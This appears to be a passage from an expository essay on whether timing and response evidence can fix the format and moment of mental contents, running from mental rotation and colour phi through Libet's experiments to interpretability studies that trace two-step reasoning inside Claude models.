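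*E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*))

*T*\*(*J*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*J*)))

*D*\*(*J*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*J*))

Here *J* is any state in the second format. The new transformation translates back to the first format, performs the old operation, and translates forward again. When the three operations run in order, each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it, so

*D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*)))

The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus.

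A small L-shaped figure on a grid of nine squares shows how this works. The picture-like format marks each square as filled (1) or empty (0). The other format lists the coordinates of the filled squares, in any order. The centre square is (0, 0), the first number increases to the right, and the second increases upwards. In the table, slashes separate the rows of the grid, which are given from top to bottom.

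| Clockwise turn | Grid | List of filled squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 / 100 / 110 | (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) |
| 90° | 111 / 100 / 000 | (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) |
| 180° | 011 / 001 / 001 | (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) |

Turning the grid by 90° moves the contents of each corner to the next corner clockwise, and the contents of each middle edge square to the next edge. Anderson's recipe turns the list by filling in a grid from the coordinates, turning that grid, and reading off the new coordinates, which gives the second list in the table. A second turn gives the third list. Either the grid or the list can then be compared with a stored L to decide whether the figure is normal or mirror-reversed.

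For the response times to match, each operation on the list must take as long as the corresponding operation on the grid. At 60° per second, a quarter turn of the grid takes 1.5 seconds. If the two translations together take 0.2 seconds, the list system must do the turn between them in 1.3 seconds. Both systems then take 3 seconds to turn the figure by 180°. If everything else takes another second, both respond after 4 seconds.

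The list also passes through a state corresponding to each intermediate grid. If Cooper showed a probe after 1.5 seconds, both systems would have reached 90° and could respond equally quickly. Her experiment can therefore rule out theories with no intermediate orientations, but it cannot distinguish the grid from a list that changes in the same steps.

The translation must preserve every distinction that the first theory uses. A list that recorded only "four filled squares" could not mimic the grid, because many different figures have four filled squares. Anderson called this condition the preservation of internal distinctions, and also required that a system be able to compute the reverse translation. He thought full propositional descriptions of pictures meet both conditions. He cited Townsend's work on serial and parallel processing as a similar case of mimicry.

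### Objections to the mimic

One weakness of Anderson's recipe is that it builds a grid inside the list system and rotates it there. If the list can behave correctly only in that way, the system still uses a picture, and the translations are extra steps. Pylyshyn made this kind of criticism in 1979. He also objected that Anderson had simply assumed the new operations could be fast enough. A theorist who can choose any duration for each operation can fit almost any set of response times.

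Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He disputed the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories, and held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Such a difference might appear in the effects of image size. Kosslyn found that people took longer to check a detail of an object when they had imagined it small. If small images have a limited grain, like a coarse grid, they may lose details that a full list of coordinates would keep. Anderson answered that people may also activate fewer propositions when they imagine something small. Kosslyn and Pomerantz called this ad hoc, but Anderson thought the limited grain was just as ad hoc.

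Anderson had already considered the extra processing that translation requires in the 1978 article. He presented the recipe only as proof that at least one mimic exists, and said that simpler ones were usually available. In the grid example, the list system can skip the pictures and replace every pair (*x*, *y*) with (*y*, −*x*). This turns (−1, 1) into (1, 1) and produces exactly the lists in the table. Anderson used the example of the letter R, described by its lines, their lengths and the angles between them. To rotate the letter, the system only has to change the angles that give its orientation. He agreed that there would be good reason to reject a mimic whose simplest operation required translating to the other format and back. He later answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

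The direct rule answers the objection that the list must contain a hidden picture, but durations still matter. A machine that processes one item at a time has to move 9 squares on the grid but only 4 pairs in the list. On a 100 × 100 grid with 300 filled squares, it has to process 10,000 squares or 300 pairs. Adding detail to the figure would slow the list system but not the grid. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Herbert Simon makes a related point with a geometry problem that can be solved by proving a theorem, solving equations or looking at a drawing. The three forms can hold the same information but make different inferences easy.

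Researchers can therefore compare how response times change across problems. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* calls this relative complexity evidence, which Pylyshyn considered the main way to choose between computational theories that predict the same responses. If people find one problem harder than another, a good theory should require more processing for the harder one, without being adjusted to fit each result.

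Cooper and Peter Podgorny tested people on polygons with 6 to 24 points. People were no slower to recognise the shapes with more points, which seems to favour a whole-image comparison. But Anderson pointed out that the incorrect alternatives for complex polygons also had more points out of place. A participant could detect one by remembering a smaller proportion of the shape, so the experiment does not show that people compared every point without taking longer. Even if it did, that would not rule out a list system, which could process all its pairs at once.

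Anderson accepted that arguments from efficiency and simplicity might show that people use more than one format. He found it plausible that the mind has separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information, because computer languages have different data structures for different jobs. But he doubted that such arguments would reveal what each format is like. He advised psychologists to build complete models that predict behaviour and not worry about ruling out every equivalent model. If an experiment refutes one model, it also refutes every other model that makes the same predictions.

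His conclusion therefore depends on how freely a theorist may choose the processes. Response times cannot determine the format if the processes can have any speed or complexity. Some formats may become much less plausible, however, given independent evidence about what brain processes can do.

### A rotating signal in a monkey's motor cortex

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence. He thought it would be unreasonable to deny that the brain held something like a picture if a neuroscientist found a grid on its surface whose pattern matched the object a person was imagining. In 1989, Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues reported less direct evidence. They trained a rhesus monkey to move a handle either towards a light or at 90° anticlockwise from it, depending on the light's brightness. They recorded cells in the motor cortex, most of which fire fastest when the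 arm moves in a particular direction, called the cell's preferred direction.

To combine the cells, the researchers drew an arrow for each one in its preferred direction, made it longer when the cell was more active, and added the arrows together. In symbols, the population vector at time *t* is

**P**(*t*) = *w*₁(*t*)**c**₁ + *w*₂(*t*)**c**₂ + … + *w*ₙ(*t*)**c**ₙ

where **c**ᵢ is the preferred direction of cell *i* and *w*ᵢ(*t*) is the change in its firing rate. On the trials that required a 90° change, this vector first pointed roughly towards the light, then turned anticlockwise to the direction of the coming movement. It turned at about 730° per second and did so before the arm moved. A 90° turn at that rate takes about 120 ms.

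The vector could also turn without the brain representing the directions in between. This would happen if a signal for the direction of the light faded while a signal for the direction of the movement, 90° away, grew. Neither signal would change direction, but their sum would rotate smoothly. It would point 18° away from the light when the first signal was three times as strong as the second, 45° away when they were equal, and 72° away when the second was three times as strong as the first.

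Cells that prefer 45° can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose each cell's response follows the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the signal. If the signal rotates from 0° to 90°, the response of a 45° cell rises from 0.71 to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0.71. If a 0° signal instead weakens while a 90° signal strengthens by the same amount, the cell's response stays at 0.71. Georgopoulos's group reported that cells preferring intermediate directions became more active partway through. Paul Cisek and Stephen Scott nevertheless argued in 1999 that overlapping signals could explain the rotation of the vector.

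Even if the vector truly rotated, that would not settle the format of a mental image. The vector gives only the direction of an arm movement and contains no picture of an object. The orientation angle in Anderson's description of the letter R would also pass through intermediate values. The recording is better evidence that the brain can change a direction gradually than that it rotates a picture.

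### Imagery in human visual cortex

In the early visual cortex, neighbouring cells generally respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so a pattern of activity there could preserve the layout of an imagined object. Kosslyn (1994) describes an experiment in which people performed the same task with large and small mental images. Activity in the medial occipital cortex, which contains early visual areas, peaked in different places depending on the size of the image. The researchers also checked response times for effects typical of imagery, to make sure people were using images to do the task.

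The difference with size fits a spatial map, but activity in a map may not carry the information that people use. Kosslyn and his colleagues tested this in 1999 by applying magnetic pulses over the medial occipital cortex. The pulses slowed people who were comparing patterns of stripes from memory. This suggests that the area contributes to the task, but the pulses could have slowed people whether the area held a picture, a list or something needed to read either.

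People blind from birth also take longer to compare objects by touch when the angle between them is larger. Mental rotation evidently does not require visual experience, so the effect of angle alone cannot show that people are rotating a visual image. Blind people's spatial representations could still preserve distances and arrangements.

More recently, researchers have identified part of the code in individual neurons. In a 2024 study, Varun Wadia, Ueli Rutishauser and their colleagues recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, in patients who had electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures followed an axis code, meaning that each neuron's firing rate rose or fell steadily along one dimension of a space of visual features. When the patients imagined particular objects, about 40% of these neurons responded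 as they had when the patients saw those objects.

This is good evidence that imagery reuses part of the code for perception. But a set of values along feature dimensions is more like a list of coordinates than a grid, since neighbouring neurons need not represent neighbouring parts of the object. Other areas, including the early visual cortex, may hold the same object in a more picture-like form. The patients were recalling objects, not mentally rotating them, so the recordings do not show whether this code passes through the intermediate orientations that Cooper's probes detected.

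## The moving spot that changes colour and the time of an experience

The people in Shepard and Metzler's experiment deliberately imagined an object turning. People can also involuntarily see movement when nothing has moved. If a small spot lights up briefly and another lights up a short distance away a moment later, viewers often see a single spot move from the first place to the second. Psychologists call this apparent motion, or the phi phenomenon, and films depend on it. Dennett and Kinsbourne used colour phi, a version in which the two spots have different colours, to argue that an experimenter can determine when the brain represents something but not the exact moment at which the person became conscious of it.

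### One spot that turns green on the way

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what people would see if the two spots had different colours. The illusion might disappear, or the moving spot might pass gradually through the colours in between. In 1976, Kolers and Michael von Grünau reported that when a red spot was followed by a green one, participants saw a single spot start moving and turn abruptly from red to green about halfway. Participants could use a pointer to mark where the colour had changed. According to Dennett's later account, as given in *The Logic of Appearance*, each flash lasted about 150 ms, with a gap of about 50 ms, so the green spot appeared 200 ms after the red one.

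The first flash gives no information about the position or colour of the second, so the brain cannot work out the change until the visual system has distinguished the green spot's colour. Suppose this takes 100 ms from when the green spot appears. If the red spot appears at 0 ms and the green spot at 200 ms, the brain can represent the spot as having turned green on the way at 200 + 100 = 300 ms at the earliest. Yet participants report that the spot changed colour before it reached the second position, which would put the change before 200 ms.

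The calculation assumes that participants cannot predict the second flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that people report the colour change on the first trial, before repeated identical trials could lead them to expect a green spot on the right.

Taps on the skin can produce a similar illusion, the cutaneous rabbit. In one version, the experimenter delivers five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, 50 to 200 ms apart. People feel the taps hop up the arm in equal steps, with the second tap already above the wrist. If the experimenter omits the taps near the elbow and on the upper arm, people feel all five at the wrist. Where they feel the second tap therefore depends on taps that come after it.

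### Letters to Calcutta

Some theorists took such results as a sign that the mind can project experiences backwards in time. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that when the brain represents an event can differ from when it represents the event as happening. They illustrated this with the British Empire in the age of sailing ships. British and American forces fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Belgium, because the news had not yet arrived. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagined when each piece of news might have reached the British commander in Calcutta.

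| Event | Day it happened | Day the news reached Calcutta |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of the treaty | 1 | 40 |
| Battle of New Orleans | 15 | 35 |

The commander can tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came before the battle, even though the letters arrived in the opposite order. He can act on the true order without having the letters delivered again in the right sequence.

Nerve signals don't record when they were sent, but the brain could work out the order of events by comparing the signals' contents. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to a film editor who slides a soundtrack along the pictures until the two fit. In colour phi, the brain could conclude at 300 ms or later that the spot had changed colour before 200 ms. This conclusion comes after its causes, even though it is about an earlier time.

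The philosopher Hugh Mellor held that order in time is an exception, because to see one event precede another, a person must see the first event first. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that the order of signals matters at an early stage. To distinguish a spot moving left from one moving right, some part of the visual system must register which position came first. After that, the content "from left to right" can reach other parts of the brain at any time before they need it. Dennett and Kinsbourne also accept that over longer periods, the order in which a person experiences events normally matches the order in which the events seem to happen, as when someone counting silently to five thinks "one" before "two".

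Dennett and Kinsbourne also argued that the brain need not produce images of the spot at the places in between, since it could just judge that the spot had moved and changed colour. Roger Shepard objected that the brain sometimes does pass through intermediate states. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne agreed, and conceded that readers could have taken their article to deny this. But they held that these states are part of how the brain reaches the judgement, and that no further process has to observe them.

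### Stalinesque and Orwellian revision

The distinction explains how a person can sincerely report that a change happened at a time when the brain could not yet have represented it. It leaves open what the person experienced before the green spot had any effect. Dennett and Kinsbourne set out two possible answers.

They call the first Stalinesque, after the show trials in which officials prepared false evidence before the public saw anything. On this account, the brain holds the red spot back until it has processed the green one. It then works out the movement and the colour change, and the person becomes conscious only of the finished version. Television stations similarly delay "live" programmes by a few seconds so that they can remove swearing.

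The other answer is called Orwellian, after the ministry in George Orwell's *1984* that rewrites old records. On this account, the person is conscious of a stationary red spot and then of a stationary green one. Within a fraction of a second, a false memory of a moving spot replaces the memory of what they experienced.

Over longer periods, this difference is clear. Dennett (1992), in *Temporal anomalies of consciousness*, imagines someone whose memory is tampered with on Monday, so that they recall a woman in a hat at Sunday's party. This person has a false memory but had no experience of the woman on Sunday. He then imagines a woman without glasses running past an observer. About a second later, an old memory of someone with glasses affects what the observer recalls. The observer may have seen her without glasses and misremembered, or the old memory may have affected how she looked to the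 observer from the start. Dennett holds that, over such a short interval, the question of which happened need not have an answer.

### What a quick button press can show

A response time seems able to settle the matter. Dennett and Kinsbourne consider asking participants to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Suppose someone presses at 300 ms, and the press takes at least 100 ms to make. By the reasoning used for the word "dog", the content red was present by 200 ms. The green spot appeared only at that point, and the visual system would not distinguish its colour until about 300 ms, so the red spot must have triggered the press on its own.

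Dennett and Kinsbourne expected people to respond about equally fast to a red spot alone and to a red spot followed by a green one. They did not run the experiment, but relied on evidence that deliberate responses are nearly as fast as the nerves and muscles allow, so people cannot be waiting an extra 200 ms before every response.

An Orwellian theorist would take this result to show that the participant was conscious of a stationary red spot, because they had agreed to press on experiencing red and pressed before green could have had any effect. A Stalinesque theorist can answer that the participant's brain detected red and started the press before the participant was conscious of anything. On this view, consciously accepting the instruction beforehand was enough to prepare an automatic response.

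| Event | Stalinesque account | Orwellian account |
|---|---|---|
| The brain distinguishes red | The person is not yet conscious of it | The person is conscious of a stationary red spot |
| The finger starts to move | An unconscious detection caused this | A conscious experience caused this |
| The brain concludes that the spot moved and turned green | This happens before the experience | This happens after the experience and changes the memory of it |
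| The person reports a moving spot | The report of the experience is accurate | The report of the experience is sincere but wrong |

The participant cannot decide between the two columns by thinking back, because both lead to the same memory. The two theorists can also agree on when and where each content arises in the brain. They disagree only about whether the brain revises the content before or after the person becomes conscious of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the theories is merely verbal.

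The same choice arises in metacontrast, in which people are briefly shown a disc, then a ring that fits closely around it, and say they saw only the ring. *Postdiction*, a 2014 review of cases in which a later stimulus affects how people perceive an earlier one, says this kind of masking works at intervals below about 100 ms. But if people have to guess whether there were two stimuli, they do better than chance. The usual, Stalinesque explanation is that the disc influenced the guess without becoming conscious. An Orwellian theorist can say that people saw the disc and forgot it almost at once.

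### Libet, Churchland and the word "go"

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and the philosopher Patricia Churchland had already disagreed in this way about real response times. Libet held that a touch on the skin becomes conscious only after up to 500 ms of activity in the cortex. He based this partly on experiments in which he applied a pulse to the skin and then stimulated the cortex directly. The cortical stimulation could change what the person reported feeling, usually only if it began within 200 ms of the pulse, but sometimes even if it began more than 500 ms after it. Libet explained why people do not notice such a delay by saying that the brain refers the experience back to the time of its first response to the touch, 10 to 20 ms after the pulse.

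Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they were conscious of a similar pulse. They took 358 ms on average. Because producing the word takes time, she argued that they must have been conscious of the pulse by about 200 ms.

Her calculation leaves 158 ms for speaking. With Dennett and Kinsbourne's figure of 100 ms for speaking, the latest time for the experience would be 258 ms, still far short of Libet's longest estimate of 500 ms. If that estimate applied to these trials, people would have said "go" an average of 142 ms before they felt anything.

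Libet accepted that this could happen. He replied that a spoken "go" is no more informative than a button tap, because people can detect a stimulus and respond to it purposefully without being aware of it. On this view, Churchland's participants did become conscious of the pulse, but only after they had begun the word. Libet preferred to let people report a few seconds later, after they had time to examine what they had felt.

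Those few seconds also give memory time to change. Libet said that this was no problem for people with normal short-term memory, but an Orwellian theorist believes that normal memory rewrites the record of the experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne therefore thought that neither Libet nor Churchland had shown that they asked participants at the right moment. They also noted that Libet's experiments had few participants and weak controls, and that nobody had replicated them.

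Churchland's result gives the latest time by which information about the touch was available. To time the experience as well, she had to assume that people say "go" only once they are conscious of the touch, which Libet denied. Libet admitted that there was no known way to determine the absolute time of an experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne went further and said that no such time exists.

### The charge of verificationism

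Several commentators thought this last step did not follow. The philosophers William Lycan and Robert Van Gulick, among others, accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the view that a statement nobody could ever check has no meaning, or no truth to it. No one can now find out how many dogs were alive in Rome on a given day in 50 BC, but there was a definite number. Perhaps there is likewise a definite moment at which someone became conscious of the red spot, even if no experiment can reveal it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad took this position, calling the difficulty a problem of method, not metaphysics.

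Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that they were not arguing from a lack of evidence. They consider experiences to be real events in the brain, with real but imprecise times. The British Empire was real too, and it learned of the peace treaty some time between 24 December 1814 and the middle of January 1815. Each official heard the news at an exact time, but the Empire consisted of its officials and institutions, so it would be arbitrary to pick one official's time as the moment the Empire found out.

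They argue that the two accounts differ only in whether the revision comes before or after the person becomes conscious of the content. This difference is real only if becoming conscious has a time at least as exact as that of the revision. But in their view, a content is conscious because of its effects on speech, memory, action and other contents. These effects happen in different places over hundreds of milliseconds, so no single moment among them is when the content becomes conscious.

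Dennett also answers the argument that such a moment must exist because signals travel inwards from the eye and outwards to the muscles, so there must be a point where one journey ends and the other begins. He compares this to the economist Arthur Laffer's argument about tax. A government raises nothing at a rate of 0%, or at 100% because nobody would work, but it does not follow that revenue rises smoothly to a single peak in between. Similarly, the brain has clear inputs and outputs, but the activity between them may have no single turning point.

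The philosopher Andy Clark thought Dennett and Kinsbourne had not ruled out a sharper boundary. Scientists might discover a functional property, which Dennett and Kinsbourne called K, that a content must have to be conscious and that begins at a definite time. Dennett and Kinsbourne agreed that something must distinguish conscious from unconscious contents, and Kinsbourne had suggested that a content becomes conscious when it is part of the temporarily dominant activity in the cortex. But dominance can be partial and brief, so it has no sharp onset. Dennett and Kinsbourne claimed that even if someone found a property with a sharp onset, nobody could give a reason why that onset, and not some other event, marked the beginning of consciousness.

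Van Gulick suggested taking brain activity already known to accompany conscious perception in clear cases and looking for it in colour phi. But clear cases may not single out one signal. Suppose that whenever people report a red spot that stays on for a second, one signal occurs 150 ms after the spot appears and another at 400 ms. In colour phi, the brain might revise the content at 320 ms. If the first signal marks the start of consciousness, the revision is Orwellian, and if the second does, it is Stalinesque. Both signals occur in every clear case, so those cases support both choices equally.

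An experimenter might block the second signal and find that people no longer report the spot. A Stalinesque theorist would conclude that the signal is necessary for the experience, while an Orwellian theorist would conclude that it is necessary for remembering the experience. Both conclusions fit the result, which is why Dennett and Kinsbourne did not expect more precise recordings to decide between them.

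The psychologist Max Velmans pointed out that the Orwellian account is in danger of being unfalsifiable. Dennett and Kinsbourne agreed, and said the same of the Stalinesque one. An extreme Orwellian could claim that people are conscious of the image sweeping across the retina whenever their eyes move, but then forget it.

Dennett (2000) later gave a more direct reason to reject experiences that leave no trace, comparing consciousness to fame in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* A novelist whose magazine cover and television appearance are cancelled because of an earthquake does not become famous, even briefly. Fame consists of its consequences, and Dennett thinks the same is true of consciousness. Being conscious of something for a few milliseconds with none of the usual consequences makes no more sense to him than being famous for a few minutes with none.

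This seems to favour the Stalinesque account, since a stationary red spot that nobody remembers was never famous in Dennett's sense. But the spot had a consequence if it caused a button press, as did the masked disc if it improved a guess. Dennett requires only that a content become available to a variety of processes, without specifying how many or for how long. His view therefore rules out the extreme Orwellian claim about the retina but gives no exact answer about colour phi.

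The three-step argument works if a content's effects are all there is to its being conscious. Ned Block, another commentator, rejected this view of consciousness. He thought that what an experience is like is distinct from the judgements and reports it leads to, and that some brain representations might have this quality while others lack it. On Block's view, the red spot either had this quality before the green one arrived or did not, even if no response could reveal which. The timing evidence shows that responses cannot decide between the two accounts, but the conclusion that there is nothing to decide also depends on Dennett's view of consciousness.

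### Changing a perception after the stimulus has gone

Since 1992, psychologists have found that events several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus can affect whether people say they saw it. In 2013, Claire Sergent and her colleagues showed people a faint striped patch and drew attention to its location only after it had disappeared. This late cue, known as a retro-cue, improved their perception of the patch. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (2024) says that later events can alter how people perceive a target for at least 400 ms after it has gone.

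The older explanation was that a retro-cue helps people keep hold of something they have already seen. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested a related possibility by asking people to reproduce the angle of the stripes. They treated each person's errors as a mixture of two kinds of trial:

distribution of errors = *g* × flat distribution + (1 − *g*) × bell curve

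On a proportion *g* of trials, the person saw nothing and guessed, so every angle was equally likely. On the rest, they had some information, and their answers formed a bell curve around the correct angle. If the cue only made memories more precise, the bell curve would become narrower. If it let people see a patch they would otherwise have missed, *g* would fall, say from 40% to 30%. Thibault and colleagues found that the improvement came overwhelmingly from fewer guesses, and concluded that the cue made people conscious of the patch more often.

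An Orwellian theorist can explain the fall in *g* differently. People may briefly see the patch on most trials and then forget it completely on some of them. A cue that prevented this forgetting would also reduce the number of guesses without making the other answers more precise. The result rules out a gradual sharpening of memory as the main cause, but the cue could still work by preventing some memories from being lost completely.

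*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) reports a similar effect of meaning. Participants saw a word very briefly before a mask covered it, and then heard another word. When the spoken word was related in meaning, they were better at detecting and identifying the written word, and they rated it as more visible. They were no better at reporting whether it was in capitals or, in another experiment, where it had appeared on the screen. The researchers had predicted this from the theory that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. They infer that people can become conscious of a word's meaning after the mask has erased its visual details.

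This is harder to explain by saying that the spoken word preserved a complete visual experience, because anyone who had seen the word clearly would presumably have seen its capitals too. But the mask might erase the memory of the capitals sooner than the memory of the meaning, so an Orwellian theorist can say that the spoken word preserved only the memory of the meaning.

Response times have not settled the question either. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* (2019) reports an experiment in which people heard sounds after faint visual targets. The researchers expected that if a sound made people conscious of a target late, their responses would be late too. Instead, people responded faster when the sound came from the same side as the target. The researchers still thought the sounds had made people more likely to become conscious of the targets.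 As with Libet and Churchland, the result could show when the experience occurred only if one already knew whether the response had to wait for it.

Michael Herzog and his colleagues have argued that the brain processes information unconsciously for long periods and puts a percept in order before we experience it. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023) presents this kind of theory, called discrete perception, as one solution to colour phi. On this Stalinesque account, people perceive nothing until after the second flash, so the brain can work out the whole event before they experience any of it.

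Some of the evidence comes from verniers, pairs of short vertical lines in which one line is slightly to the left or right of the other. If a vernier appears for 30 ms and one with the opposite offset replaces it for another 30 ms, people see a single, combined vernier. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026) reports that a magnetic pulse to the brain can change what they see up to 360 ms after the first vernier appears. Depending on when the pulse comes, the combined vernier looks more like the first or more like the second. The brain must therefore keep some separate information about the two verniers for most of that time.

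The 2026 study used brain recordings to follow longer sequences of verniers and also found a long period of unconscious integration before conscious perception. The length of this period varied, even within the same kind of experiment. If consciousness has a sharp onset, its delay after the stimulus is not fixed, so an experimenter cannot measure the delay in one task and subtract it in another.

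Both accounts must assume more to explain these findings. A Stalinesque theorist who accepts a delay of 360 ms must also accept that people do a great deal before they are conscious of what they are responding to. Kirchner and Thorpe's participants, for example, could look towards an animal after 120 ms. An Orwellian theorist must suppose that people have two separate experiences of the verniers and lose both every time before they can report either. The Stalinesque account fits the verniers and the masked words better if we take people's reports as accurate unless there is reason to doubt them, but an Orwellian theorist rejects that rule for interpreting reports.

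Other researchers have moved closer to Dennett and Kinsbourne's position. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* (2026) describes perception and memory as a continuum, in which later events can still shape what people perceive. *Dynamic predictive coding* describes results from Hinze Hogendoorn and his colleagues that also fit the idea that the answer to what a person saw depends on when one asks. Their participants watched a moving object that sometimes unexpectedly reversed direction. Quick responses reflected where the object would have been if it had not reversed, while slower ones reflected a position that took the reversal into account. Both positions were available to guide a response at some point, and there is no better reason to treat one than the other as what the person "really" saw at that moment.

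### Colour phi in a network of 200 units

Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, produced a form of the illusion in a small artificial network. The network had inputs for three positions and two colours, 200 randomly connected units, and five outputs, one for each position and one for each colour. They trained only the connections to the outputs, so that the network would identify a single coloured dot. The training never included a dot that jumped from one side to the other and changed colour.

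They then presented a red dot on the left followed by a blue dot on the right, at shorter and shorter intervals. When the interval was short enough, the outputs for "middle" and "blue" briefly rose above a threshold of 0.5 while the output for "right" was still below it, so the network indicated a blue dot in the middle before it indicated one on the right. Of 100,000 random networks, 1,867 did this.

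In these networks, the outputs appear in the order that people report, so the illusion does not require delaying the red dot or rewriting a memory afterwards. The second dot presumably begins to affect the colour output before the network has finished computing that dot's position. Keuninckx and Cleeremans conclude that colour phi may be a side effect of how such systems process signals, and that it has no special connection with consciousness. They did not compare the model with human data, and fewer than 2% of the networks showed the effect, so the brain may produce the illusion differently.

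They nevertheless disagree with Dennett and Kinsbourne on one point, arguing that if perception is physical, some activity in the brain must correspond to what the person perceives. In their model this is the output layer, which they even call the Cartesian theatre. But although they could record every unit at every step, they chose the output layer and the 0.5 threshold for the start of perception themselves, rather than finding them in the recordings. A threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 could have produced the same illusion with a different starting time.

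## A language model's one-step answers and the contents behind them

Given the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model may continue with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It could also have learned from its training text that "Dallas", "state" and "capital" together go with "Austin", without internally representing Texas. Both routes produce the same word and take the same time, because the model runs the same number of layers either way.

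Once control trials have ruled out a habit of writing "Austin", the answer shows that some internal state depended on Dallas, but not that this state represented Texas. An experimenter could also ask about small towns whose names rarely appear near a state capital's, since the model is less likely to have stored those answers. Correct answers would show that the model can take two steps, though it might still use a stored answer for Dallas.

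In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the Texas step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in October 2024.

### The route through Texas

The researchers could record every activation, but single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network, the replacement model, to approximate Claude's activations using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them.

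For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They dropped the features that contributed little and grouped similar ones by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated others that lead the model to name a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model does take the two steps but also uses a shortcut.

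The graph describes the replacement model, not Claude, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something other than a capital.

They then used a prompt about Oakland to identify the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been decodable but unused, the answer would have stayed the same. There would also be no reason to expect the capital of California if the intervention had merely disrupted the model.

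The result doesn't show how much the model normally relies on Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which may be far from any state the model reaches on its own. A change that strong could override a shortcut that normally contributes a good deal to the answer.

Tracing also leaves things out. For each prompt, the researchers add terms to make up the difference between the replacement model and Claude, and nobody can interpret those terms. They also take Claude's attention patterns as given. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text, so the graph doesn't show why the model used information from one word and not another. In a prompt about opposites, an important step worked by changing the attention patterns, so the method missed it.

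Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover a small fraction of what the model does. Because they hold activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, the effects on features before that layer always agree with the graph, so checks of those effects cannot fail. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

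### Earliest and latest layers

The two bounds on when a content was present have a counterpart in layers. If the content first becomes available at layer *ℓ*, then

earliest layer ≤ *ℓ* ≤ latest layer

The earliest layer is the first at which the network can have worked the content out from the text. The latest layer depends on how much work remains:

latest layer = last layer − layers needed to turn the content into the answer

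Suppose a model has 40 layers, cannot represent Texas before layer 8, and needs at least 5 layers to get from Texas to "Austin". If it uses Texas to reach the answer, a representation of Texas must first appear between layers 8 and 35. Both the 8 and the 5 have to come from evidence other than the answer.

An experimenter can estimate the window by replacing Texas with California at one layer at a time. At layer 4 the swap might do nothing, because later layers would still derive Texas from "Dallas". At layer 20 the model might answer "Sacramento". At layer 37 it might answer "Austin" again, because the remaining layers no longer use the name of the state.

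Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared swaps at different depths in later Claude models. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a layer's activations tend to make the model write. Let *h* be the list of activations at one position and layer. The researchers calculated how a small change in *h* would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

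*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*_ℓ(*t*), for all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

word scores = *W* × norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, and norm is a rescaling step. Each token in the vocabulary then has a direction in the activations at each layer. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, the experimenter can swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged.

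One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

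Swapping the intermediate contents took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, so the model used the intermediate content before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" direction had contained a little of "8", and the swap had therefore changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

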